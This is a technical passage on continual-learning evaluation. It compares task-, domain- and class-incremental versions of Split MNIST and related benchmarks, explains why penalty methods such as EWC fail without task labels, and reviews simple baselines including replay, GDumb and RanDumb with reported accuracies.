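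A model can also use the task label in its hidden layers. The supplement to *Three types of incremental learning* compares separate heads with context-dependent gating on ten-task Permuted MNIST. Gating keeps one shared head but switches off a different random 60 percent of the hidden units for each task. Fine-tuning scored 78.88 percent without the task label, 79.29 percent with separate heads and 90.55 percent with gating. EWC scored 94.30, 94.83 and 96.87 percent in the same three conditions. Separate heads added only about half a point to either method, so a paper that reports only "multi-headed" results on this test gives little indication of how much the task label can help.

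### One picture, three readings

Farquhar and Gal describe a network that has learned the first four tasks of Split MNIST, so it has seen the digits 0 to 7, and then receives a picture of a 1. A 1 looks rather like a 7, which the network saw more recently. Suppose its output scores are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
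| Score | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The network turns scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to each score and dividing by the total. In the class-incremental reading, the total includes all eight digits. The 7 gets 81 percent of the probability and the 1 gets 4 percent, so the answer is wrong. In the task-incremental reading, the experimenter reveals that the picture comes from the first task, so the total includes only 0 and 1. The 1 now gets 95 percent, and the same network gives the right answer.

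A domain-incremental network would have only two output units, but the same scores give an idea of what would happen. The scores for the odd digits total 86 percent, so the answer would be "odd", which is right only by luck because the network has mistaken one odd digit for another.

Most of the methods that Farquhar and Gal tested can still tell old classes apart as long as they are told which task an image comes from. An evaluation that provides the task label can therefore make a method appear to have solved a problem that it hasn't.

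### What the label is worth on each test

Van de Ven and Tolias ran Split MNIST in all three scenarios. With the task label, EWC reached 98.64 percent accuracy, compared with 87.19 for fine-tuning. EWC's accuracy fell to 63.95 in the domain-incremental version, where fine-tuning reached 59.21, and to 20.01 in the class-incremental version, where fine-tuning reached 19.90. Generative replay, which mixes generated images of the old digits into later training, stayed above 90 percent in all three.

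A class-incremental score of 20 percent is twice the chance level, but, as with fine-tuning earlier, it means the model can still classify only the last task.

The domain-incremental scores need a similar correction, because guessing between even and odd is right half the time. If a network is perfect on the last task and guesses on the other four, its average accuracy is $(4 \times 50 + 100)/5 = 60$ percent. Fine-tuning scores 59.21, and EWC is only four points above the 60 percent baseline.

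Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias repeated the comparison with more methods, 20 runs each, and a random assignment of digits to tasks. The table gives final average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 84.32 | 60.13 | 19.89 |
| EWC | 99.06 | 63.03 | 20.64 |
| SI | 99.20 | 66.94 | 21.20 |
| LwF | 99.60 | 71.18 | 21.89 |
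| Replay of 100 stored images per digit | 98.98 | 93.75 | 88.79 |
| Generative replay | 99.50 | 95.57 | 90.35 |
| Joint training | 99.67 | 98.59 | 98.17 |

The methods score nearly the same in the first column, where LwF ranks above both forms of replay. In the third column, LwF is about two points better than fine-tuning, while replay is about 70 points better. Joint training scores only a point and a half lower in the third column than in the first, so ten-way classification isn't hard in itself.

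The results were similar on CIFAR-100, a set of small color photographs in 100 classes, split into ten tasks. With the task label, EWC scored 76.34 percent and fine-tuning 61.43. Without it, EWC scored 8.24 percent and fine-tuning 7.71. But generative replay also did poorly in the class-incremental version, at 9.67 percent, probably because photographs are much harder to imitate than digits. Replay of stored images reached 37.57 percent and joint training 49.78. So class-incremental Split MNIST does expose the weakness of penalties, but a method that scores well on it may still do poorly on harder images.

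Sharp boundaries between tasks aren't the cause either. The supplement describes a version of Split MNIST in which each pair of digits gradually gives way to the next, and the fifth pair gives way to the first at the end. A modified SI scored 98.59 percent with the task label and 42.72 without, slightly below fine-tuning's 43.06. The two lower scores are about double the usual 20 percent, presumably because the model has recently trained on both the fifth and first pairs.

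On Permuted MNIST, by contrast, Van de Ven and Tolias found that EWC scores almost the same with the task label (94.74 percent) as without it (94.31 percent, in the domain-incremental form). One reason is that each task contains all ten digits, so no output goes through a whole task in which training only lowers its score, as happens on Split MNIST.

A second reason is that a model can easily tell which task a shuffled picture belongs to. In experiments by Hsu and colleagues, joint training on Permuted MNIST reached 98.01 percent accuracy when the model received the ordering and 97.95 percent when it had to name both the digit and the ordering. A method that works without task labels on Permuted MNIST may therefore still need them on streams in which the tasks look alike.

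### Splitting the class-incremental problem in two

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, write the class-incremental prediction as a product. If each image belongs to exactly one task, then

$$P(\text{class } j \text{ of task } k \mid x) = P(\text{class } j \mid x, \text{task } k) \times P(\text{task } k \mid x)$$

The first factor is within-task prediction, which is the entire problem in task-incremental learning. The second is task identification. In the example with the picture of a 1, within-task prediction gives 0.95, but the first task has a total probability of only 0.0425, so the product is the 4 percent found earlier.

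The usual classification loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class, so the losses of the two factors add up. In the example, the loss is 0.05 for within-task prediction and 3.16 for task identification, so nearly all of it comes from identifying the task, which the model would not have to do if it were given the task label.

Kim and colleagues prove that a class-incremental model is good if both parts are good, and that any good one must contain good versions of both, even if nobody designed them separately. They also prove that task identification is equivalent, up to bounds, to out-of-distribution detection, the ability to recognize that an input is unlike anything in a given set of training data. The theory covers what a finished model must achieve but not how to train it.

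Experiments by Kim and colleagues show that a method can classify well within each task but identify the task poorly. HAT, which reserves parts of the network for each task and forgets almost nothing, scored 99.9 percent on Split MNIST with the task label and 81.9 percent without it. HAT does better than EWC here because it keeps the old parts intact, but nothing makes the scores from different parts comparable. When Kim and colleagues trained each part with CSI, a detection method that uses rotated copies of the training images as examples of images that don't belong to the task, accuracy without the label rose to 94.4 percent. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 62.7 to 87.8 percent, while accuracy with the label rose only from 96.7 to 98.7 percent, so most of the gain came from better task identification.

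In *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021) stopped simple replay methods from learning features that separate classes of different tasks, and measured forgetting with a metric designed for class-incremental learning. They found that forgetting was not the main cause of low performance. A method can therefore remember everything it learned and still do badly if it never learned how the classes of one task differ from those of another.

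### Why penalties can't supply the missing comparison

Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias hypothesize that EWC and SI fail because learning to tell 2 from 3 while preserving the distinction between 0 and 1 doesn't teach a network to tell 1 from 2. Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019) prove the same idea in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*.

Suppose the network turns an image $x$ into a list of features $\phi(x)$, and the score of class $i$ is the dot product of $\phi(x)$ with a weight vector $A_i$. To classify an old image of class $i$ correctly, its score must beat that of every new class $j$:

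$$\phi(x) \cdot A_i > \phi(x) \cdot A_j$$

Training can never compute both sides of this inequality, because $A_j$ doesn't exist yet during the old task and $x$ is no longer available during the new one. It therefore can't correct the weights if the inequality is false. The penalty protects the comparisons among old classes, and the model learns the comparisons among new classes from the new data.

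Lesort and colleagues give an example with two features and four images. The first task has an image of class 0 at $(-1, 1)$ and one of class 1 at $(1, 1)$, and training finds $A_0 = (-1, 0)$ and $A_1 = (1, 0)$. A perfect penalty then freezes both vectors. The second task has an image of class 2 at $(0, -2)$ and one of class 3 at $(-3, -2)$, and training finds $A_2 = (1, 2)$ and $A_3 = (-1, 3)$. These are all the scores:

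| Image | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of class 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| Of class 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Of class 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| Of class 3 | 3 | −3 | −7 | −3 |

When the model compares only the classes within a task, it classifies every image correctly. For the first image, the correct class scores 1 and the other scores −1. For the last image, the scores are −3 and −7. When the model compares all four classes, it classifies every image incorrectly. Ordinary single-headed training would fix the last two rows, because the new images are available and training can raise the scores of their correct classes above those of the old classes. It can't fix the first two rows because the old images are not available.

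The learned features can also be inadequate. If the first task is to tell white cats from black cats and the second is to tell white dogs from black dogs, color is enough to solve both. Even if a penalty preserves the color feature perfectly, the network still can't tell a white cat from a white dog.

To test the argument, Lesort and colleagues trained networks on three ten-class datasets in turn: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). With task labels, EWC and two related methods did significantly better than fine-tuning. Without labels, the networks had to choose among all 30 classes, and these methods did almost as badly as fine-tuning, apart from an unstable gain for one EWC variant. Replay with 100 stored images per class worked well in both settings. Lesort and colleagues had tuned the penalty strengths for the version with labels,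 which puts the penalty methods at some disadvantage in the other version. But Farquhar and Gal had tried much stronger penalties on Split MNIST without success, so tuning probably doesn't explain the failure.

The proof shows only that a penalty can't guarantee the missing inequality, so the inequality may still hold in some cases. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, OWM, which stores no old images and confines the learning of each task to directions orthogonal to those of other tasks, scored 95.8 percent on class-incremental Split MNIST, while HAT with CSI scored 94.4 percent. On CIFAR-10, however, OWM scored 51.8 percent and HAT with CSI scored 87.8 percent. Some of that gap may be because OWM ran on an older network architecture, but a researcher who had tested only on Split MNIST would have preferred the method that did far worse on photographs.

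### Output units created in advance

One step of the proof depends on a detail that papers often leave out, namely when the network gets its output units. Lesort and colleagues assume that the units for new classes appear when the classes do. Hsu and colleagues tested both options on class-incremental Permuted MNIST, which needs 100 output units for ten orderings. EWC's jump from 26.32 to 91.95 percent came up earlier as evidence about shuffled pixels, but other methods also changed:

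| Method | Units added as classes arrive | All 100 units from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (Adam) | 14.02 | 42.32 |
| EWC | 26.32 | 91.95 |
| SI | 58.52 | 79.36 |
| Replay of stored images | 96.25 | 96.24 |

A unit added along with its class is trained first on positive examples, which teach it to give a high score, whereas a unit that exists from the start is trained first on negative ones. While the network learns the first ordering, training pushes down the scores of all 90 units not yet in use. The network therefore learns in advance that images in the first ordering don't belong to class 57, and EWC can protect that knowledge along with the rest. In the terms of the proof, $A_j$ now exists while the old images are still available.

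This helps only if learning class 57 later doesn't undo it. With shuffled pixels, the new class depends on very different inputs from the old ones, so the earlier learning survives. On Split MNIST, learning to recognize a 7 means raising the score of "7" for slanted strokes, which also raises it for a 1. That would explain why EWC stayed at about 20 percent there with either option. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias also found little difference between the options in their experiments, and kept all units active because the Bayesian reasoning behind EWC requires it.

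Creating all the output units in advance also tells the model how many classes will arrive. That may be reasonable in a factory with a fixed parts catalog, but not for a system that will meet an unknown number of classes. The choice can also change which method performs better. SI beats EWC by 32 points when units are added as classes arrive, but loses by 13 when all the units are present from the start. If a paper doesn't report which choice it made, readers can't tell whether its results are comparable with another paper's.

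### Methods that do compare old and new classes

Replay trains on old images, or imitations of them, alongside new ones, so training can compute both sides of the inequality. This is the simplest explanation for its lead in the class-incremental column. It also needs few images. In Hsu and colleagues' experiments, replay with the 1,100 stored images reached 90.78 percent accuracy on class-incremental Split MNIST.

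Another approach is to train a separate model for each class and compare the classes only at test time. The generative classifier in van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias's comparison uses one small generative model per class and assigns each test image to the class whose model gives it the highest likelihood. Learning a new class does not change the other models, so little is forgotten. The classifier scored 93.82 percent on class-incremental Split MNIST. On CIFAR-100 it scored 46.83 percent, close to joint training's 49.78 and well ahead of replay. It used more parameters than most of the other methods, and all methods on CIFAR-100 started from layers pretrained on similar photographs.

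Researchers have also continued to improve task identification directly. *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning* (2023) proves that class-incremental learning is possible in principle if out-of-distribution detection is. *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (Lin, Shao and colleagues, 2023) argues that an ordinary detector wastes information because it checks whether an image looks unlike its own task without considering what else the image might be. In class-incremental learning, the alternatives are known to be the other tasks, and the model may have stored examples of them. The method uses this information to compare how likely the image is under the detector's own task and under the others.

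### Five requirements, and what happens without each

Farquhar and Gal argued in 2018 that standard evaluations favor regularization methods, and set out five requirements for a better one. New data should resemble old data enough to cause some confident mistakes. All tasks should share one set of output units. The model should not receive task labels at test time. It should not be free to retrain on earlier tasks. There should be more than two tasks. Farquhar and Gal accept that some applications don't need all five, but want researchers to say prominently which ones are missing.

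Class-incremental Split MNIST is the simplest test that meets all five, and they recommend it as a toy baseline. On that test, VCL and EWC did well only on the most recent task. Variational generative replay (VGR), which uses the same kind of network as VCL but trains on generated images of old tasks, was the only method with a nearly perfect score. VCL with a store of 40 old images per task scored in between. The ranking was the same on Fashion-MNIST.

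They then relaxed the requirements one at a time:

| Requirement dropped | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance between tasks | Permuted MNIST | Nearly every published method does well |
| Shared output units | Multi-headed Split MNIST | All methods do well |
| No task labels at test time | Single-headed training, but only the right pair of outputs counts at test time | All methods do well |
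| No retraining on old tasks | Single-headed Split MNIST, cycling through the tasks several times | Regularization methods still do badly |
| More than two tasks | Only the first two tasks of Split MNIST | VCL with stored images looks as good as VGR |

The third experiment is the most informative because it keeps the single head and training of the class-incremental version and changes only how the outputs are read. Methods that had failed in the class-incremental version now did about as well as VGR. The penalties had therefore preserved the old within-task distinctions, as Kim and colleagues' later theory would lead one to expect, but the network had lost the ability to choose between tasks. Multi-headed experiments can't isolate this as well, because separate heads also change how the network trains.

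The fourth experiment suggests that the ban on retraining is a different sort of requirement, because dropping it doesn't hide the weakness of penalties. The ban is there for realism. A Mars rover would have to drive back to old terrain to train there again, and a hospital may want to delete old patient data. Farquhar and Gal note that keeping even a small amount of old data may break privacy laws, which is a problem for the methods that win. Storing forty images per task is allowed only because the ban applies to unconstrained retraining. If a setting allows no stored data, the evaluation has to exclude stored-image replay, and generative replay may need checking too, because a generator could reproduce its training examples.

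### When the task label really is available

Defenders of task-incremental tests can point out that many systems know their task. A musician who learns the piano and then the violin always knows which instrument they are playing, and an athlete knows which sport. Kim and colleagues give the example of one task that classifies dog breeds and another that classifies kinds of animals. The building-site camera from the start is another example, because the user's question about footwear or hard hats determines the task. Van de Ven and colleagues add in their 2024 chapter that the task label may be clear from context, or easy to infer because the inputs differ so much.

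Farquhar and Gal argue that continual learning is usually unnecessary when the model knows which task it faces at test time. If a Mars rover can reliably tell rock from dust, it can keep a separate model for each and switch between them.

Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias tested this on Split MNIST without giving the separate models extra capacity. Their shared network had two hidden layers of 400 units and about 478,000 weights. They compared it with five small networks, one per task, each with two hidden layers of 100 units, for a total of about 444,000 weights. The small networks scored 99.57 percent, compared with 99.06 for EWC and 99.20 for SI. LwF scored 99.60, a lead smaller than the measurement uncertainty. EWC beat fine-tuning by nearly 15 points but scored half a point lower than the separate networks, which involve no continual learning.

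When the total size is fixed, separate networks get smaller as tasks accumulate, and none can use what another has learned. A continual learning method can therefore outperform them by sharing useful features between tasks. This happened on task-incremental CIFAR-100, where separate networks scored 76.83 percent, LwF 78.59 and a more elaborate form of generative replay 79.14. EWC scored lower than separate networks, at 76.34. Task-incremental experiments are worth running on data like these, where tasks have useful features in common, provided that the baseline is separate networks of the same total size instead of fine-tuning.

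The defense is weaker than it looks if the system has to infer the task itself. The supplement to *Three types of incremental learning* points out that recognizing the task is itself a class-incremental problem, because the model must learn to distinguish a growing number of tasks that it never sees together. Rock and dust may be easy to tell apart, but a rover that meets a third type of ground also has to update the component that distinguishes them.

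### Choosing the scenario from the application

The scenario should follow from what information the system will have when it is in use, and a single application can mix several scenarios. When the diagnostic system moves from one hospital to another, the hospital is known, so the model could receive it as a label with every patient. A researcher should then compare the model with a separate model for each hospital. If the researcher withholds the label, the change of hospital is domain-incremental, since the diagnoses stay the same. But if doctors later add a new disease, nobody can tell the model whether the next patient has an old disease or the new one. This makes the problem class-incremental too, with or without the hospital label, and a test that covers only the change of hospital would miss that part.

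When a network has one output unit per class, scoring it twice, once with all outputs competing and once with only those of the correct task, takes almost no extra computation. If the second score is much higher, the network can still separate the classes within each task but can't identify the task, and a better penalty is unlikely to close the gap. If both scores are low, the network has lost the ability to separate classes within earlier tasks, or never learned to.

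## Running simple methods first

The usual baseline is fine-tuning, which is so weak that a new method can beat it by a wide margin and still do no better than something much simpler. Several research groups have therefore run methods with few or no continual learning mechanisms on the standard tests. These methods often matched the specialized ones, and on Split MNIST some matched joint training, leaving better methods no room to improve.

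### Optimizers and plain penalties

The simplest change keeps the network and the data and replaces only the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight by its gradient times a fixed learning rate. Adagrad also takes the weight's history into account:

$$\Delta w_i = -\frac{\eta\,g_i}{\sqrt{\sum g_i^2}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g_i$ is the current gradient of weight $i$, and the sum runs over every gradient the weight has received so far. A weight that received large gradients during the first task moves less during the second, unless the optimizer is reset between tasks. Adam, the most common optimizer in these experiments, instead uses a running average in which old gradients fade.

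Adagrad has an effect close to EWC's, though it wasn't designed for continual learning, because EWC's importance values are averages of squared gradients, which Adagrad also accumulates. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) replaces EWC's usual importance values with the squared gradients that an optimizer has already accumulated. This worked slightly better than the standard calculation on Split MNIST, Permuted MNIST and split CIFAR-100.

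Another simple method is a plain L2 penalty, which is EWC with every $F_i$ set to 1, so it penalizes changes to all weights equally. Hsu and colleagues compared these simple methods with the specialized penalties, running each method ten times. The table gives final average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Task-incremental Split MNIST | Domain-incremental Permuted MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with Adam | 93.46 | 74.12 |
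| Fine-tuning with SGD | 97.98 | 84.56 |
| Fine-tuning with Adagrad | 98.06 | 91.98 |
| L2 penalty | 98.18 | 91.08 |
| EWC | 97.70 | 91.04 |
| SI | 98.56 | 93.94 |
| Joint training | 99.52 | 97.90 |

On Permuted MNIST, EWC beats fine-tuning with Adam by 17 points. Fine-tuning with Adagrad beats Adam by 18 points without any protection against forgetting, so EWC's lead over Adam is weak evidence for the method. SI still beats fine-tuning with Adagrad by about two points.

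Hsu and colleagues gave the penalties an advantage by searching for the best strength for L2, EWC and SI without doing a similar search for Adagrad. EWC also has to know when a task ends, and Adagrad doesn't. However, EWC can do somewhat better than it did here, as van de Ven and Tolias showed with much stronger penalties. On a sequence of 78 tasks, the best-tuned penalties kept a small lead over Adagrad. On class-incremental Permuted MNIST, SI scored 58.52 percent, far above Adagrad's 29.09, but EWC scored 26.32, slightly below Adagrad.

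Loke and colleagues found something similar when they replicated EWC. On three pixel orderings, EWC preserved the first task better than plain SGD or an L2 penalty. Over ten orderings, with ten epochs on each, plain SGD didn't forget much, and EWC was significantly more accurate than SGD only on the first task. When the tasks were rotations of the digits, from 0 to 90 degrees, EWC was noticeably ahead on the whole sequence as well.

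They also found a problem with the original recipe, which stops training on a task when validation error starts to rise. Their validation data included all earlier tasks, so training on most tasks stopped after about two epochs, because the network had begun to forget the old ones. This kind of stopping rule protects old tasks whatever method is used, and it requires data from those tasks.

### Replaying a few stored images

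None of these methods helped with class-incremental Split MNIST, where Adagrad did no better than EWC and SI. Plain replay with 1,100 stored images scored 90.78 percent, far ahead of them. Hsu and colleagues then stored each pixel as an 8-bit integer instead of a 32-bit number, which fit four times as many images into the same memory and raised the score to 95.59 percent. That beat GEM (92.20) and two methods that train a generator to imitate old images (91.24 and 92.56).

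Replay helps even when it stores very few examples. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, trained networks on 20 pixel orderings and showed them each example once. Fine-tuning reached 53.5 percent accuracy, EWC 63.1 percent, replay with one stored image per class about 70 percent, and joint training 83 percent.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had rejected training directly on stored images when they designed GEM, because they expected the network to overfit to them. Chaudhry and colleagues found that the network does memorize the stored images, but that this does little harm if it trains on new data at the same time. They trained a network on MNIST, kept ten images, and then moved on to a rotated version. Training on the ten images alone reduced accuracy on the first task from 85 to 40 percent, but training on them together with the new task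 gave better accuracy on the first task than fine-tuning on the new task alone.

Memorization does have a drawback, however. In *Rehearsal revealed*, Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021) report that replay with 100 stored images scored 72.9 percent on class-incremental Split MNIST. Twenty extra training steps on only the stored images, after each task, raised the score to 82.3 percent. They argue that replay leaves the network's weights at the edge of the region that suits the old tasks, where the network does well on the stored images but not on the rest of the old data, and that the extra steps move the weights back inward. A new replay method that gains nine points on this test may only be moving the weights in the same way.

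### GDumb: store images, then train from scratch

*GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020), short for "greedy sampler and dumb learner", takes the idea to its extreme with a method that does no learning while the data arrive.

The sampler stores up to $k$ images, split as evenly as possible across classes. Each class's share is $k$ divided by the number of classes seen so far. When a new image arrives, the sampler stores it if its class is new or has less than its share. If the store is full, the sampler first deletes a random image from the class with the most stored images. On Split MNIST with $k = 500$, the store holds 250 images of each digit after the first task, 125 after the second and 50 at the end. The sampler doesn't need task boundaries.

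The learner trains a network only when someone asks for predictions. It starts from random weights and trains on the stored images, using the same settings on every benchmark with no tuning. For a task-incremental test, it ignores the classes outside the given task, so the same trained network works for both kinds of test.

GDumb scored 91.9 percent on class-incremental Split MNIST with 500 stored images. The best rival, which replays the stored images whose predictions are most likely to get worse after the next weight change, scored 87.6 percent with the same storage limit. As Prabhu, Torr and Dokania explain in their supplement, this version of the test uses only 1,000 images per task, so GDumb kept a tenth of the images its rivals saw. Its score is therefore less impressive than if the 500 images had come from MNIST's full training set, of which they would be less than 1 percent.

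With the full training set and 4,400 stored images, GDumb scored 97.8 percent, and the best specialized method in the same comparison scored 97.9. Hsu and colleagues' joint training had reached 97.53 with the same size of network and all 60,000 images, so the other 55,600 images offered no further gain on this test. In the supplement, GDumb reached 97.2 percent with only 250 stored images, 25 of each digit, using a smaller convolutional network, which makes use of the relationship between neighboring pixels.

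### Where GDumb loses

MNIST suits GDumb because a few examples per class represent the whole class well, which isn't true of photographs. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania ran GDumb on CIFAR-100 in 20 steps of five classes, with 2,000 stored images. Its accuracy, averaged over the steps, was 45.2 percent. BiC, a replay method that also corrects the network's bias toward recent classes, averaged 63.8 percent. After the last step the gap was wider, with GDumb at 24.1 percent and BiC at 46.9. BiC also trains on the images that don't fit into the store, which clearly helps on this stream.

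The result depends heavily on how the classes are divided. In another version, the network learned 50 classes at the start and then one new class at a time. The best method, PODNet, scored 61.4 percent, GDumb 58.4 and BiC 47.1. Methods that train along the way tend to lose some accuracy at each step, whereas GDumb's score depends only on what is in the store at the end.

GDumb also does worse than plain replay when the store is small. On task-incremental CIFAR-100 with 13 stored images per class, GDumb scored 60.3 percent, and Chaudhry and colleagues' plain replay scored 68.5 percent. Replay is hardly more complicated than GDumb, so a researcher should run both.

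### Is GDumb a continual learner?

Verwimp and colleagues call GDumb controversial and doubt that it counts as continual learning. It starts from random weights every time, so nothing it learned from one task can help with the next, and the only problem left is choosing which images to store. They also explain that it does so well because a fresh network can look for a good solution anywhere. A network that trains on one task after another stays near the weights that suited the first task, and the region that suits every task shrinks as tasks accumulate.

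*Encoders and Ensembles for Task-Free Continual Learning* (2021) found GDumb the best method on MNIST in the paper's own setting, but also notes a practical drawback, which is that GDumb's design rules out forgetting but requires more computation at test time.

Prabhu, Torr and Dokania measured training time on the 17-task CIFAR-100 stream. GDumb took 60 seconds, compared with 105 for fine-tuning, 250 for EWC, 449 for a faster version of GEM and 5,238 for GEM itself, even though the other methods ran on a faster graphics card. But GDumb's figure covers a single training run at the end of the stream. A system that has to answer questions after every task would train 17 times. The store grows by 65 images per task, so if training time is proportional to the number of stored images, the total would be about nine times as high, or 540 seconds. That is about a tenth of GEM's time but longer than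 the other three methods took, and the total would rise further if questions arrived more often than tasks ended.

These objections are good reasons not to build a robot around GDumb, and Prabhu, Torr and Dokania say it doesn't solve the general problem. But the objections don't weaken GDumb as a check on a benchmark, because if a method that obviously isn't a continual learner gets the top score, the benchmark isn't measuring continual learning. GDumb has become a standard baseline. For example, *Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty* (2026) compares its new method with GDumb, EWC and several kinds of replay.

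### The ceiling in multi-headed Split MNIST

Prabhu, Torr and Dokania also compared GDumb with published results on multi-headed Split MNIST, the most popular version of the test at the time:

| Method | Final average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GDumb | 99.77 |
| LwF | 99.60 |
| MAS | 99.22 |
| SI | 99.09 |
| EWC | 98.64 |
| GEM | 98.42 |

Four more methods in the comparison fall inside this range, so the best and worst of the ten are 1.35 points apart. GEM makes about seven times as many errors as GDumb, and this difference is much larger than the reported uncertainties, which are at most 0.22 points. But differences between papers are just as large. EWC scored 97.70 percent in Hsu and colleagues' experiments and 99.12 percent in van de Ven's *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025). This 1.42-point difference, for the same method on nominally the same test,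 is larger than the gap between the best and worst methods in the table.

Van de Ven's experiment shows how the ceiling hides real differences. Researchers compute EWC's importance values in several ways, some much cruder than others, and rarely say which they used. He compared five of these methods, with 30 runs each. On task-incremental Split MNIST, all five scored between 98.93 and 99.12 percent, while fine-tuning scored 85.41 percent. Yet the best penalty strength differed by orders of magnitude among the five methods, so the calculations were far from equivalent. He suggests that the test may be too easy to show the difference in performance.

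On task-incremental Split CIFAR-10, the scores ranged from 83.28 percent for a common shortcut to 84.91 percent for the exact calculation. This 1.63-point gap is uncertain, because each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points. But it is much larger than the 0.19 points that separated the five versions on MNIST, and it supports computing the values exactly, on fewer images if necessary.

### RanDumb: random features and a linear classifier

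Split MNIST is not hard even for methods that, unlike GDumb, are not allowed to store images. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) showed this with RanDumb, a method that stores no images, sees each image only once and trains no network.

RanDumb builds on an old, simple classifier, the nearest class mean. The classifier keeps a running average of the images of each digit and assigns a new image to the closest average. The average 3 changes only when another 3 arrives, so training on 8s can't damage it. The classifier scores 82.0 percent on raw MNIST pixels. Streaming linear discriminant analysis (SLDA) also keeps a running covariance matrix, which records how the pixels vary together, and uses it to discount variation that all digits share. It scores 88.0 percent.

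The weak point of both is that they work on raw pixels, where straight boundaries separate the digits poorly. RanDumb first turns each image $x$ into a much longer list of features:

$$\phi(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\left[\cos(\omega_1\cdot x),\ \sin(\omega_1\cdot x),\ \ldots,\ \cos(\omega_D\cdot x),\ \sin(\omega_D\cdot x)\right]$$

The vectors $\omega_1$ to $\omega_D$ are random numbers, drawn once before any data arrive and never changed. They are useful because $\cos a\cos b + \sin a\sin b = \cos(a-b)$. The dot product of two feature lists is therefore the average of $\cos(\omega\cdot(x-y))$ over the random vectors, and for a suitable choice of distribution this comes close to

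$$\phi(x)\cdot\phi(y) \approx e^{-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2}$$

The right-hand side is 1 for identical images and falls toward 0 as they become less alike, at a rate set by $\gamma$. A linear classifier on these features can draw curved boundaries between the original images. RanDumb uses 25,000 features and then applies the same procedure as SLDA. It picks the class $c$ with the smallest distance

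$$(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top} S^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average feature list of class $c$ and $S$ is the covariance matrix that all classes share.

Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues took their main test from Zając, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), *Prediction Error-based Classification for Class-Incremental Learning*. Each task has a single class, and the learner passes over the data once. That paper's method, PEC, trains a small network per class to copy the outputs of a fixed random network, then picks the class whose network has the smallest error. The table gives final accuracy in percent. miniImageNet is a set of photographs in 100 classes.

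| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 10.1 | 10.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Nearest class mean on pixels | 82.0 | 27.7 | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| SLDA on pixels | 88.0 | 41.4 | 18.8 | 12.9 |
| GDumb, 500 stored images | 91.0 | 50.7 | 8.2 | – |
| PEC | 92.3 | 58.9 | 26.5 | 14.9 |
| RanDumb | 98.3 | 55.6 | 28.6 | 17.7 |
| Joint training, one pass | 98.3 | 74.2 | 33.0 | 25.3 |

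On MNIST, RanDumb matches joint training. The setting is hard for EWC because the network trains on one class at a time and has no other classes to contrast it with. But RanDumb also reaches 98.3 percent on the usual five-task Split MNIST, where the best replay method with 100 stored images reached 90.7 percent.

RanDumb computes the same averages and covariance matrix whatever order the images arrive in, so it gets the same score on Split MNIST as on ordinary MNIST in shuffled order. It wasn't tested on Permuted MNIST, and it would probably do less well on the domain-incremental version, because its average 7 would blend sevens from many pixel orderings.

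RanDumb stores no images, but its covariance matrix for 25,000 features has about 312 million distinct entries, compared with 47 million pixel values in the whole MNIST training set. With 1,000 features, the matrix has only about 500,000 distinct entries, and accuracy on MNIST falls by 3.6 points to about 94.7 percent, which is still higher than PEC's.

The results on photographs are less clear. RanDumb also trained on a mirrored copy of each photograph, and without the copies its lead over PEC on CIFAR-100 would shrink from 2.1 points to 0.4. On CIFAR-10 it scored lower than PEC, and also lower than GDumb once GDumb could store 1,000 images and reached 61.2 percent. RanDumb's 28.6 percent on CIFAR-100 is poor by ordinary standards. It looks good only because a network that sees each photograph once reaches 33.0 percent even with all classes mixed.

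### Frozen pretrained features

Most practitioners would start from a network pretrained on a large image collection. Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues tested whether it helps to keep training such a network. They froze a pretrained vision transformer, trained only a linear classifier on its features, and compared this with methods that continue to adapt the network. The data stream started with two classes and then added one at a time.

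The frozen network reached 86.8 percent on CIFAR-100, matching SLCA, which keeps training the pretrained network. It scored 64.9 percent against SLCA's 54.2 on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of everyday objects, and 67.1 against 18.2 on a dataset of car models. Methods that learn prompts, which are small additional inputs for the frozen network, mostly collapsed. Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues suspect that prompts learned from two classes don't generalize to later ones. But they also kept the competing methods' original settings, which weren't chosen for streams that add one class at a time, so some of the collapse may be due to tuning.

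Joint training reached 86.6 percent on ImageNet-R and 86.9 percent on the cars dataset, about 20 points above the frozen network. Unlike MNIST, these datasets therefore leave room for a method that adapts its features well.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Randomized Representations in Online Continual Graph Learning* (Donghi, Zambon and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to networks of connected items, such as financial transactions that arrive one by one. An untrained random encoder with an SLDA classifier generally beat the specialized methods, by up to 30 percent, and often came close to joint training.

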